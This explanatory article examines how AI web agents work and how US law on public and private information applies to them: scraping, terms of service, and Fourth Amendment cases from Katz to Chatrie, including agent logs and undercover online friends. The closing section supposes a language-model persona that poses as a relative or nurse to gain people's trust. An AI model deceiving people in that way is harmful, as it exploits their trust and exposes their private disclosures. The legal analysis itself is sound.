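# Which norms should govern AI agents acting in online spaces

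## What do AI agents do online, and what do "public" and "private" mean in law?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions online, such as clicking, fetching, buying or posting, to carry out a task. Asked to find a dinner table for six on Friday, for example, an agent might open restaurant websites, compare the free times, and report back or make the booking. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that in late 2025 models became able to finish web tasks they had previously failed. When legislatures and judges developed most of the law that now applies to agents, they had in mind people at keyboards, simple programs that copy pages, and police officers looking for evidence. Much of that law depends on whether something online is public or private. Lawyers use the two words in several senses, and a developer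 who confuses those senses can get the rules badly wrong.

### What happens during a web task

OpenAI's help pages describe the steps in some detail, although the products change quickly. The company has already replaced the agent described in *ChatGPT agent* with ChatGPT Work, but the older page gives the clearest account of how the agent works.

An AI agent receives a task in ordinary language and can get the web pages it needs in two ways. It can fetch a page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page, as text. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), which tests whether agents obey websites' rules, gave its agent a single tool that took a web address and returned the page's HTML. The agent could use the tool up to five times before writing its answer. An agent can also operate a browser. ChatGPT agent took screenshots of a remote browser window to decide where to click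 or type, and used further screenshots to adjust when something went wrong.

If a site required a login, ChatGPT agent paused and handed the browser to the user, and the system captured no screenshots while the user typed the password. The browser then kept its cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning visitor, so the agent could still be signed in next time. The agent then extracted information, such as a price, an opening hour or a person's name, and, where the task called for it, filled in a form, shared a file or changed an account setting. It asked the user to confirm steps with serious consequences.

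An agent's activity online leaves a record. In the ScrapeBench set-up, this is an ordered list of every address the agent fetched. ChatGPT agent kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, and OpenAI allowed itself up to 90 more days to clear them from its systems. A limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors could look at the material, for instance to investigate abuse. A screenshot of a discussion thread also records the names and words of everyone on the visible part of it, and they cannot delete it themselves. Users could set ChatGPT agent to repeat a finished task daily, weekly or monthly, and *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (Willison, 2026) lists scheduled tasks among the features of its successor.

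### Crawlers, user-directed agents and logins

A crawler is a program that fetches pages in bulk for whoever runs it, with no individual user behind each visit. A user-directed agent does a specific task for a person who could have done it by hand. OpenAI runs both and gives each its own user-agent string, the label that a browser or program sends to identify itself to a website. GPTBot is a crawler. A site owner who does not want pages used to train AI models can refuse it in robots.txt, a file that states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. ChatGPT-User is the label on visits that a user's request triggers. In its guidance to developers, OpenAI takes the view that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to these visits because a person initiated them.

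ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which runs remotely, identifies itself more reliably. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, it attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, which a site's owner can check to confirm that the visit came from ChatGPT. The owner cannot tell from the signature which person sent the browser or why.

Both crawlers and user-directed agents can scrape websites, which means collecting their content automatically. Pattison and colleagues want the law to treat user-directed agents more favourably than crawlers, but they grant that an agent asked to choose a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages or send a sub-agent to do it. They argue for separate treatment on the grounds that an agent can be confined to tasks that its user could do and has a right to do, which is true of some agents some of the time. They also accept that agents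 can work in ways no human could match. An agent that reads four thousand profiles at one person's request will look much like a crawler to the site's owner and to the people whose profiles it reads.

It also matters whether an agent is viewing what a site has agreed to show to anyone (logged-off access) or only to account holders (logged-in access). OpenAI's cloud browser went from logged-off to logged-in access in less than two months. When it launched in July 2026, it handled only public pages, and tasks stopped at any page that required a sign-in. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gave examples such as finding flights, checking whether a nearby shop had an item in stock, and asking businesses for quotes through public forms. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) tried a version in late August that could use sites behind a login without revealing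 the user's credentials to the model. A later edition of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the browser keeps its cookies and signed-in sessions separate from those on the user's device.

The other design, in which ChatGPT works inside tabs that the user already has open in Chrome, came in October. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that in Work mode it can send messages, fill in forms and download files there. Such an agent starts with access to any accounts those tabs are signed in to. OpenAI had earlier made this access an explicit setting in Atlas, its own browser. In logged-out mode, the agent used no existing cookies and entered no account without the user's specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser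 after not even a year* that OpenAI withdrew Atlas in July.

An agent that logs in to a user's account can collect friends' posts, group threads and direct messages. The people who shared these with the account holder may not have expected software to read them. Logging in also changes the agent's legal position, because the account holder will usually have accepted the site's terms.

### Three legal relationships

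When someone calls a page public, the claim may concern any of three pairs of parties, and a different body of law governs each.

Constitutions limit what police and other officials may find out about people. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and judges decide whether an intrusion was a search largely by asking whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Only the government, or someone acting for it, can breach this rule, so a shop's AI agent acting only for the shop cannot breach it, however much it reads.

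Between a site's owner and a visitor, the legal question is whether the person or program may use the site, and on what conditions. Pattison and colleagues set out three American sources of law that an owner can turn to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. Terms of service are the contract that a website offers its visitors or account holders, and many now prohibit bots. Trespass to chattels is an older claim for interference with someone's movable property, which can succeed when automated visits damage or burden the owner's servers. All these claims belong to the owner, not to the people who wrote the site's content. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity concerns whether an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's.

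Privacy and data protection law governs the relationship between a person and whoever collects information about them, whether that is a data broker, an employer or a neighbour. European law protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is public. Many US state privacy statutes exempt publicly available information.

A single forum post can show how the three differ. A woman writes under her own name, on an open forum for people with epilepsy, that she had a seizure in March. Anyone can read the thread without an account, but the forum's terms of service forbid automated collection.

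A detective who reads the post has probably not searched anything in the constitutional sense, because the woman showed it to the whole world. But the post being public does not settle whether a data company's agent may copy the thread along with thousands of others. On Pattison and colleagues' summary of the American cases, logged-off viewing is not access without authorization under the CFAA, so that anti-hacking statute would do little for the forum's owner. The owner might still have a claim for breach of contract based on the ban in the terms. The woman's claim against the company depends largely on where she lives. In Germany the post is still her personal data, and the company needs a legal basis for holding it. In an American state whose privacy statute exempts publicly available information, she may have no claim under that statute. The copying could still violate what the philosopher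 Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it.

### The public square

American speech law uses the word "public" in another sense. In 2008 North Carolina made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use commercial social networking sites that they knew were open to minors. Lester Packingham, who had been convicted of a sex offense as a college student, posted on Facebook in 2010 to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket. A police officer noticed the post, and the state prosecuted him, as it did more than a thousand others under the same law. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the US Supreme Court overturned this second conviction, and all eight participating justices agreed on the result. The Court held that even if the law was neutral about what people said, it restricted far more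 lawful speech than the state could show was necessary to protect children.

In *Packingham v. North Carolina*, Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the eight justices, began with streets and parks, the traditional places where Americans have a right to speak and listen, and described social media as "the modern public square". A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *First Amendment* (2017), read this as a full commitment to analysing the internet in spatial terms. The other three justices did not join his opinion. In a concurrence reprinted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington in *Packingham v. North Carolina*, Justice Samuel Alito complained of "undisciplined dicta" (remarks that the decision did not need). He asked whether a state could keep a convicted child molester off a dating site for teenagers if all of the internet was like a public street.

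Unlike most town squares, Facebook belongs to a company, and the US Supreme Court considered the legal consequences in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube had challenged 2021 laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove, rank or label their users' posts. Texas forbade platforms with more than 50 million monthly users to "censor" anyone on the basis of viewpoint, and it defined censoring to include everything from outright bans to showing a post less prominently. In her opinion (reproduced in FindLaw, 2024), Justice Elena Kagan relied on earlier cases about a newspaper that did not want to print a politician's reply and a parade whose organisers did not want to admit a particular group. She reasoned that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage are also compilations of other people's speech, and that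 a state may not reorder them because it would prefer a different balance of opinion.

The Court's formal ruling was narrower than its reasoning. It vacated both appeals decisions and sent the cases back because the lower courts had concentrated on the best-known feeds and had not worked out what else the laws covered. At argument, nobody could say whether they covered direct messages, Gmail's filtering or Venmo payments. Alito maintained that everything in the opinion beyond this ruling was nonbinding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wondered whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the removal of "hateful" content to an AI tool. The litigation continues. In June 2026, Techdirt reported that the federal district judge in Florida had refused both sides a judgment without trial.

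*Packingham* and *Moody* are easier to reconcile than "public square" and "private curator" suggest, because in both cases the Constitution restrains a state. North Carolina could not shut a citizen out of the places where people now talk, and Texas, if the majority's reasoning in *Moody* holds, cannot tell the owner of such a place what to display there. Packingham won no right against Facebook, and his case gives none to an agent working for a user. *Moody* concerned the posts that platforms choose to show, so it does not settle whether a platform may turn away a visitor's software.

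The Court did not hold in either case that anyone is free to collect what people post. Collection came up in *Packingham* only in passing, when Kennedy assumed, without deciding, that a state could pass a narrow law barring a sex offender from "using a website to gather information about a minor". That assumption concerned only people convicted of sex crimes, so it does not set a general rule. But the same opinion called social media a public square, and the five justices behind it saw no contradiction between a right to read and speak there and a ban on compiling information about a particular child.

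## When does the US Constitution protect what people do online?

*Packingham* and *Moody* concerned who may speak online and who may edit, while the Fourth Amendment governs how much officials may find out about people there. The leading case is now *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. The Amendment's protection depends largely on whether the police carried out a "search". If they did, they generally need a warrant. To get one, they must show a magistrate probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime, and describe specifically what they want to examine. If there was no search, the Amendment places no limit on what they did.

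### Katz and the third-party doctrine

Judges once decided whether officials had conducted a search by asking whether they had trespassed on someone's property. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that a wiretap was not a search. The Court stopped relying on property alone in *Katz v. United States* (1967), which also involved eavesdropping on telephone calls. The test judges now use comes from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion in *Katz*. An official intrusion is generally a search if a person has tried to keep something private and society is prepared to recognise that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

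In the 1970s the Court made a large exception. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) it held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cancelled cheques and deposit slips that officials had obtained from his bank. The Court reasoned that he had given the information to the bank voluntarily, that its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and that he had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Under what lawyers call the third-party doctrine, information that someone voluntarily gives to a third party loses its constitutional protection.

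People routinely share information with technology companies just by using their products, so a broad reading of the third-party doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Congress filled part of the gap with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what email, social media and cloud companies may disclose. It also requires the government to obtain legal process ranging from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the type of information.

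In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the content of emails that a commercial provider stores for them. The government therefore needs a warrant to make the provider hand over the emails, and the court found the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government get them without one. The ruling binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

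The Supreme Court itself retreated from the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell sites to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected. The Court refused to apply the doctrine because the records revealed far more about him than a cheque or a dialled number would, and because he had not "shared" them in any ordinary sense. A phone generates these records by operating, and people can hardly take part in modern life without one.

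*Carpenter* built on *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which five justices thought that long-term GPS tracking of a car invaded its driver's privacy, even on public roads. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, many harmless observations can add up to a search. The majority in *Carpenter* called its decision narrow. It held that obtaining seven days of cell-site records was a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

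### The Midlothian robbery

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and left with $195,000. Witnesses and surveillance footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were within a defined area around a crime scene. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

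The warrant covered Location History, an optional Google service that more than 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, using GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cell-site signals, even when the owner wasn't using the phone. At the time, Google kept the logs on its own servers. The police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union, and Google disclosed the data in three steps.

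| Step | What Google handed over | Period | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle, without names | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | 19 |
| 2 | Locations inside and outside the circle, without names | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | 9 |
| 3 | Users' names and contact details | – | 3 |

The warrant gave officers little guidance on how to choose the phones for the second and third steps. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence, officers first asked for the wider data on all 19 phones and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. The data for three of those nine still showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

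Okello Chatrie was one of the three people Google named. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right afterward. He asked the trial judge to exclude the location data. The judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data under an exception for police who rely on a defective warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit held that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of his movements to Google. When the full appeals court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

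### Why two hours of location data was a search

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, thought the case for protection was at least as strong as in *Carpenter*. Cell-site records had placed Carpenter in a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles an average of 101 times a day. Location History placed Chatrie within about 20 metres and commonly took 720 readings a day. It could also estimate a phone's elevation, which could distinguish a visit to a doctor's office on the first floor from a visit to a private flat on the tenth. Both kinds of record let the police look back at people and places that nobody suspected at the time.

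Kagan also considered Location History more personal than cell-site records, which most phone customers do not know exist. Google's users could edit their histories and consulted them, for example to remember a restaurant. She compared the service to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The NACDL's advisory *Chatrie v. United States* points out that the Court had not previously recognised these kinds of data as private. The NACDL is the association of criminal defence lawyers whose Fourth Amendment Center litigated the case, so it has an interest in a wide reading. The comparison was part of Kagan's reasoning, but the holding itself concerns location.

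The government's main argument was that two hours of data reveals too little for obtaining it to count as a search. Kagan replied that a person can reasonably want to keep private even a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. She added that the amount of information had never been the test. The police in *Katz* obtained only 18 minutes of recordings, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Officers with access to Location History also choose in hindsight which two hours to take from a complete record, so she saw the short window as a convenience for them and no real limit on their power.

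The government conceded that following someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this concession defeated the government's argument, because officers cannot know in advance where a trail will lead, and what a search turns up does not determine whether it was lawful.

The other argument was that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. People can use a phone without Location History, and the government estimated that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan answered first that Google repeatedly asked people to turn it on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that it might give the records to the government. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in dissent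 that Google does tell its users that it may share location data with law enforcement.

Kagan's broader answer matters more for other online services. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, such as sending an email or uploading a photo, requires choosing to use a feature. If each such choice forfeited protection, *Carpenter* would cover only people who carried a phone and never used it. A rule based on popularity would be no better, since judges would have to decide what share of users makes a service unavoidable, and protection could lapse when an app became less popular. She concluded that people don't give up protection for private information merely by using a phone in the ordinary way.

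### The other opinions, and what remains undecided

Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Jackson joined Kagan's opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch cast a sixth vote for the result but would have reached it without *Katz*. He sees no basis for the *Katz* test in the Constitution's text, and he argues that nobody knows whether it depends on what people do expect or on what they ought to be able to expect. He thinks judges are badly placed to determine either.

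He asked instead whether the data belonged to Chatrie. The Amendment protects people's "papers" and "effects", and at the founding "effects" meant most kinds of personal property. Google's agreement called the location data the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Leaving the data with Google did not end his ownership, just as giving car keys to a valet does not give away the car. If a majority adopted this approach, the wording of a company's user agreement could decide whether the Constitution protects its users' records.

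In the principal dissent, Alito would have applied *Miller*. Google used the location data for its own business, including advertising, so he considered it a party to an exchange, like the bank in *Miller*, rather than a neutral custodian. He also distinguished *Carpenter* because this case involved two hours of data, a search centred on a public place and a service that most users do without. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined him on those points and wrote a short dissent saying that she did not object to *Carpenter*, but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the principal dissent in which Alito argued that the Court should not have decided the case.

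Alito's strongest objection, in a passage no other justice joined, concerned where the new line falls. Card payments can reveal a person's doctors, religion and politics about as well as a map of their movements can, yet *Miller* still leaves bank records unprotected. He asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the third-party doctrine still covered all three, but he expected the limits the majority set on its ruling not to last. Kagan did not say how far her reasoning extends.

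The Supreme Court also did not decide whether Chatrie's rights had been violated. A search with a valid warrant is lawful, so the Fourth Circuit must now consider whether this warrant had probable cause and enough detail at each of its three steps. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that at least the second and third steps failed. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids.

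Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, explain that how widely police can use geofence warrants depends on the standard judges choose. If police need probable cause to think that everyone inside the geofence committed the crime, most of these warrants would be impossible. If it is enough that everyone there may have evidence to offer as a suspect or witness, as Kavanaugh suggested at argument, many would be allowed, including some aimed at protests.

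Chatrie probably won't benefit from the ruling, because the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Google can no longer answer geofence warrants, because it moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025. Other apps, such as Starbucks's, still collect precise locations.

### Why openly visible posts stay outside

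The woman who posted on the open epilepsy forum gains no protection from *Chatrie*. She did not try to keep the post private, as the *Katz* test requires. Kagan's reasons for setting aside the third-party doctrine do not help the woman either. Kagan wrote that Location History was not truly shared in the normal sense of "wanting a third party to see ...", whereas someone who posts on an open forum does want other people to see the post.

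Older decisions support the same conclusion. The Court has found no reasonable expectation of privacy in a car's movements on public roads or in rubbish left at the kerb. Kagan did not overrule the road case, *United States v. Knotts* (1983), but distinguished it, partly because phones go into homes and doctors' offices. Lower courts have generally found no protected privacy interest in a number plate that anyone on the street can see. Under these decisions, a detective or an AI agent sent by the detective may read the epilepsy thread without a warrant.

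This result is the same however sensitive the post is, although readers may find that hard to accept about a medical disclosure. The result is less clear if the police compile years of someone's posts, because the reasoning in *Jones* and *Carpenter* could then apply. Posts that only approved friends can see also complicate it, because officers sometimes get approved under a false name.

### When a private searcher works for the police

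The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so the woman has no claim under it against an insurer that sends an agent through the forum for its own purposes. Private parties may also take what they find to the police. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a parcel company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Court held that the agents' second look at what the employees had already seen was not a search. Officials who search further than the private party did need a separate justification.

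The Fourth Amendment does apply when a private party acts as "an instrument or agent of the Government", a phrase from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) that Gorsuch relied on in *Chatrie*. The government does not need to have explicitly ordered the search. In *Skinner*, railways tested employees for drugs and alcohol under federal rules. Some of the tests were optional for the railways, but the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to those too, because the government had encouraged them and wanted access to the results.

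The same reasoning applies when the private party's tool is an AI agent. A detective cannot avoid the need for a warrant by asking a security company to have its agent open a suspect's mailbox. An email provider that scans accounts for its own reasons and then reports a crime is much less likely to be treated as acting for the government. In cases between these two, judges have to decide how far officials prompted or steered the search. Acting for the police is not in itself a violation, so a contractor's agent can read an open page on an officer's behalf if the officer could lawfully read it.

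US law enforcement and intelligence agencies have also bought sensitive records from data brokers instead of compelling companies to disclose them. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that payment should make no difference if people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data. Their argument fits Kagan's reasoning well, but the Court did not address purchases. Because agencies buy in secret, few people can challenge the practice, and Laperruque and Ringrose think Congress could act faster than the courts.

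### The logs of a user's AI agent

An AI company can hold an extensive record of what a user's agent has done, such as the browsing history and screenshots that ChatGPT agent kept. Whether police need a warrant for these records depends largely on how revealing they are and whether the user truly shared them, the two considerations that Kagan took from *Carpenter*.

Agent logs are revealing because they can combine a request in the user's own words with every page the agent opened to carry it out. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, observe that a prompt is often a paragraph disclosing the user's motives and state of mind, whereas a search query is a few words.

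It is harder to say whether the user shared them. An email provider carries messages to other people, but an agent's user communicates with the company's own system and wants it to act on what it receives. A prosecutor could argue that this is ordinary sharing and that the company resembles the bank in *Miller*. Laperruque and Ringrose would ask whether the company was the intended recipient or merely a steward of the information. Someone who asks an agent to rebook a flight isn't trying to tell OpenAI's staff about the trip.

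Kagan's opinion favours this second view. She treated exposure to Google as a by-product of using its service, even though Google also used the data itself. But she was writing about phones, which nine in ten Americans own, and someone who runs an agent from an office computer would have to persuade a judge that her reasoning applies there too. Suarez and Mieczkowski, who write for defence lawyers, therefore advise against relying on *Chatrie* alone. They would base the claim on *Warshak*, because a prompt, like an email, is content that a person writes and entrusts to a provider. Even the law professor Orin Kerr, who supported the government, accepted in the *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their "online virtual private lockers", but he thought Chatrie probably lacked the necessary control over his records.

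State courts had already disagreed about search histories, the closest comparison to an agent's browsing record. Colorado's supreme court recognised a privacy interest in Google searches in 2023, relying on the state constitution. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary search records. Fallon, a litigator, cites that decision to show how aggressively some courts still apply the third-party doctrine. The NACDL now urges defence lawyers to revisit rulings like *Kurtz*.

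The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories. Suarez and Mieczkowski reviewed the chatbot cases in mid-July and cited none that applied *Chatrie* to a chat log or browsing record. The two Manhattan rulings they discuss mainly concern lawyers' confidentiality. In one, a judge held that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In *United States v. Kim*, the defendant objected that a warrant to OpenAI would expose privileged work with his lawyer. The judge first told OpenAI not to respond, according to Inner City Press (2026). Later in June, the judge refused to quash the warrant but left the defendant free to claim privilege over particular items.

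In *Kim* the government had a warrant, so the court did not need to decide whether it needed one. The harder dispute may be over what a warrant can cover. In September 2025 federal investigators in a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two prompts he had given ChatGPT, one of them a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify who had written them. OpenAI's policy at the time was to ask police to identify the account unambiguously, and Stanford CIS (2025) asked how the company would respond if a prompt matched several people's accounts.

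Such a request can cover many innocent people when the prompt is more common. Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two main parties' headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there. Google called it "grossly overbroad". AI agents could lead to more of these demands, because a website cannot tell which user sent ChatGPT's cloud browser, and an investigator trying to identify that user would have to ask OpenAI.

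A warrant requirement would also leave other ways to get the same logs. Police can read them on a phone if its owner agrees to a search, as they did in one vandalism case. Opponents in a civil lawsuit can demand them too. TechSpot describes a Michigan employment dispute in which a tyre salesman had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could recover his deleted emails. His former employer used those questions to argue that he had tried to hide evidence.

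An agent's screenshot of a group thread also captures what others wrote, so a search of it can expose them as well as the user. Alito's dissent cites the settled rule that a defendant cannot object to a search by asserting someone else's rights. Under that rule, the user could not object on behalf of the rest of the group. The other members would have to show that they had their own reasonable expectation of privacy in what they posted.

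## Are posts, groups and messages with a limited audience private?

Suppose the woman with epilepsy had written about her seizure in a group open only to a few hundred approved members. American law would give her some protection, and how much would depend mostly on who read the post and how they got access to it. The constitutional cases usually involve police officers who joined a suspect's audience under a false name. Statutes on stored messages and wiretapping provide the main rules for employers, companies and other private parties.

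### Police officers as online friends

In April 2017 a Boston police officer, Joseph Connolly, sent a Snapchat friend request to a private account called "Frio Fresh", using an account with a made-up name and the app's default picture. The owner accepted, which let Connolly watch the owner's "stories", photos or videos that friends can replay for up to 24 hours. One story showed a person from the chest down holding what looked like a revolver. About half an hour later, another showed Averyk Carrasquillo in a gym that Connolly recognised. Officers went to the gym, chased Carrasquillo and found a revolver in his pocket.

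In *Commonwealth vs. Averyk Carrasquillo*, a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, Justice Gaziano (2022) told judges to decide whether someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy in social media posts by weighing all the circumstances, including the precautions the person took, who else could reach the material and how the police got it. Carrasquillo had argued that people always have that expectation in what they post to a private account, while prosecutors had argued that nobody has it in anything they post to social media. Gaziano rejected both rules because he expected a fixed answer to fit later technology badly.

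Carrasquillo had several circumstances in his favour, as he used a pseudonym on a private account and could delete a story before it expired. The same court, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, had held in *Commonwealth v. Delgado-Rivera* that people keep no reasonable expectation of privacy in texts stored on the recipient's phone. Gaziano thought stories left the sender with more control than texts, and compared them to letters written in disappearing ink. He acknowledged that most courts had relied on the third-party doctrine alone and found no privacy in social media posts. He thought that showing a video to about a hundred friends reduced Carrasquillo's privacy interest but did not end it.

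Carrasquillo lost because of his own conduct. He gave inconsistent answers about his privacy settings, and the trial judge found that he did not really know what they were. He said he accepted only people he knew, but he had accepted a stranger with a random name and no photograph. He had also given Connolly permission to enter. Gaziano held that Connolly's false identity did not cancel this permission, because otherwise almost all undercover police work would be unconstitutional.

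Delaware's supreme court had reached the same result with a shorter argument. Detective Bradley Landis befriended Terrance Everett on Facebook using a false name and pictures from the internet, then checked his page one to three times a week for at least two years. In November 2015 he saw a photo of a handgun on a nightstand, and Everett was convicted of possessing the gun and sentenced to 15 years. Valihura (2018), in *Everett v. State of Delaware*, reasoned that anyone who accepts a friend request takes the risk that the new friend is a police officer. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Pride* (2019), the defendant had posted a video of himself wearing a gold chain stolen in a robbery. His lawyer stressed that the platform was meant for private messages that disappear after viewing, but the court still let the jury see what a detective had collected as his "friend".

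In *United States v. Chavez*, Cogburn (2019), a federal judge in North Carolina, found a reasonable expectation of privacy in friends-only posts. Manuel Chavez, a defendant in a sweepstakes fraud case, had limited most of his Facebook content to between three and four hundred friends and could explain why. Investigators used a warrant to get sixteen categories of data from Facebook. Cogburn held that the third-party doctrine covers information people direct to a business but not what they send through it to someone else. The government objected that Chavez hardly knew many of his friends. Cogburn found the implications of this argument startling, because it would let a judge decide that messages to an estranged parent deserved no protection.

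*Chavez* conflicts with *Everett* less than it first appears to. Under both opinions, the police can use posts that a friend shows them. Cogburn would require a valid warrant for the platform's copy, while Valihura expressly left open what would happen if the police went to Facebook. Cogburn's decision does not bind other courts, and Chavez gained little from it. Cogburn found the warrant too broad but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

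### Can a platform's terms remove the expectation?

In January 2023 Snapchat's scanning software flagged a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account as known child sexual abuse material. Snapchat sent it to a national clearinghouse, which forwarded it to Wisconsin's Department of Justice. An analyst there was the first person to watch the video, and did so without a warrant. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *COA reverses suppression in state's appeal, holds no reasonable expectation of privacy* (2024), the state's court of appeals found that Gasper had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the video because he had uploaded it in violation of Snapchat's terms of service.

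That reasoning would have applied far beyond this crime. Almost every platform reserves a right to inspect accounts, so the police could have read a great deal of private material without a warrant because users had accepted the terms of service. In January 2026 the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Michael Joseph Gasper*, upheld the result on other grounds and vacated the lower court's reasoning.

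Justice Rebecca Dallet, concurring, thought the appeals court was wrong. A driver who breaks a car-rental contract keeps a reasonable expectation of privacy in the car, and a hotel guest who lets housekeeping into a room has not let in the police. She saw no reason to treat online contracts differently. Her argument is persuasive, but the majority did not adopt it, and several federal trial judges have held that a platform's terms can defeat a user's expectation of privacy.

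The majority relied on *Jacobsen*, the damaged-parcel case, and held that Snapchat's software had searched the video even though no employee had watched it, and that the analyst was virtually certain to learn nothing significant beyond what the scan had revealed. Justice Susan Crawford disagreed, reasoning that nobody learns what a video shows from its match with a known file. Federal appeals courts have split on the same question. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits did not require a warrant, while the Second and Ninth did.

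This dispute matters for AI systems that read private messages on a platform's behalf. Snapchat's tool compared the video with files that people had already identified, but a language model may flag a message as a threat when no person has reviewed it. An officer who opens that message could easily learn something new, so the Wisconsin ruling gives weak support for opening it without a warrant. Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to review his case, which went to the justices' conference of 28 September, according to the docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

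### Does "misplaced trust" cover an AI persona?

The undercover cases rest on *Hoffa v. United States* (1966). The union leader Jimmy Hoffa had talked about wrongdoing in his hotel suite in front of a companion who was helping the government. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect Hoffa's mistaken belief that the man would keep quiet, because Hoffa had invited him in and chosen to speak in his presence. Lawyers call this misplaced trust, and Valihura applied it both to friends who turn informer and to friends who were officers from the start.

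If a judge looks at one user at a time, this reasoning fits an AI persona (a fake account run by a language model) fairly well. The user accepted the friend request and wanted the new friend to see the posts. Detectives may hide that they are detectives, so it is hard to see why hiding that the friend is software should make a constitutional difference.

The fit is worse when a persona imitates someone the user has reason to trust. Gaziano wrote in a footnote that the result might change if an officer posed as a close friend or relative, because people have trouble checking identities online. A language model could study a family's public posts and write convincingly as a cousin, or join the epilepsy group as a nurse. Valihura noted that the Supreme Court has protected hospital patients who reasonably expected their test results to stay with medical staff. A group member who confided in the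 false nurse could make a similar argument.

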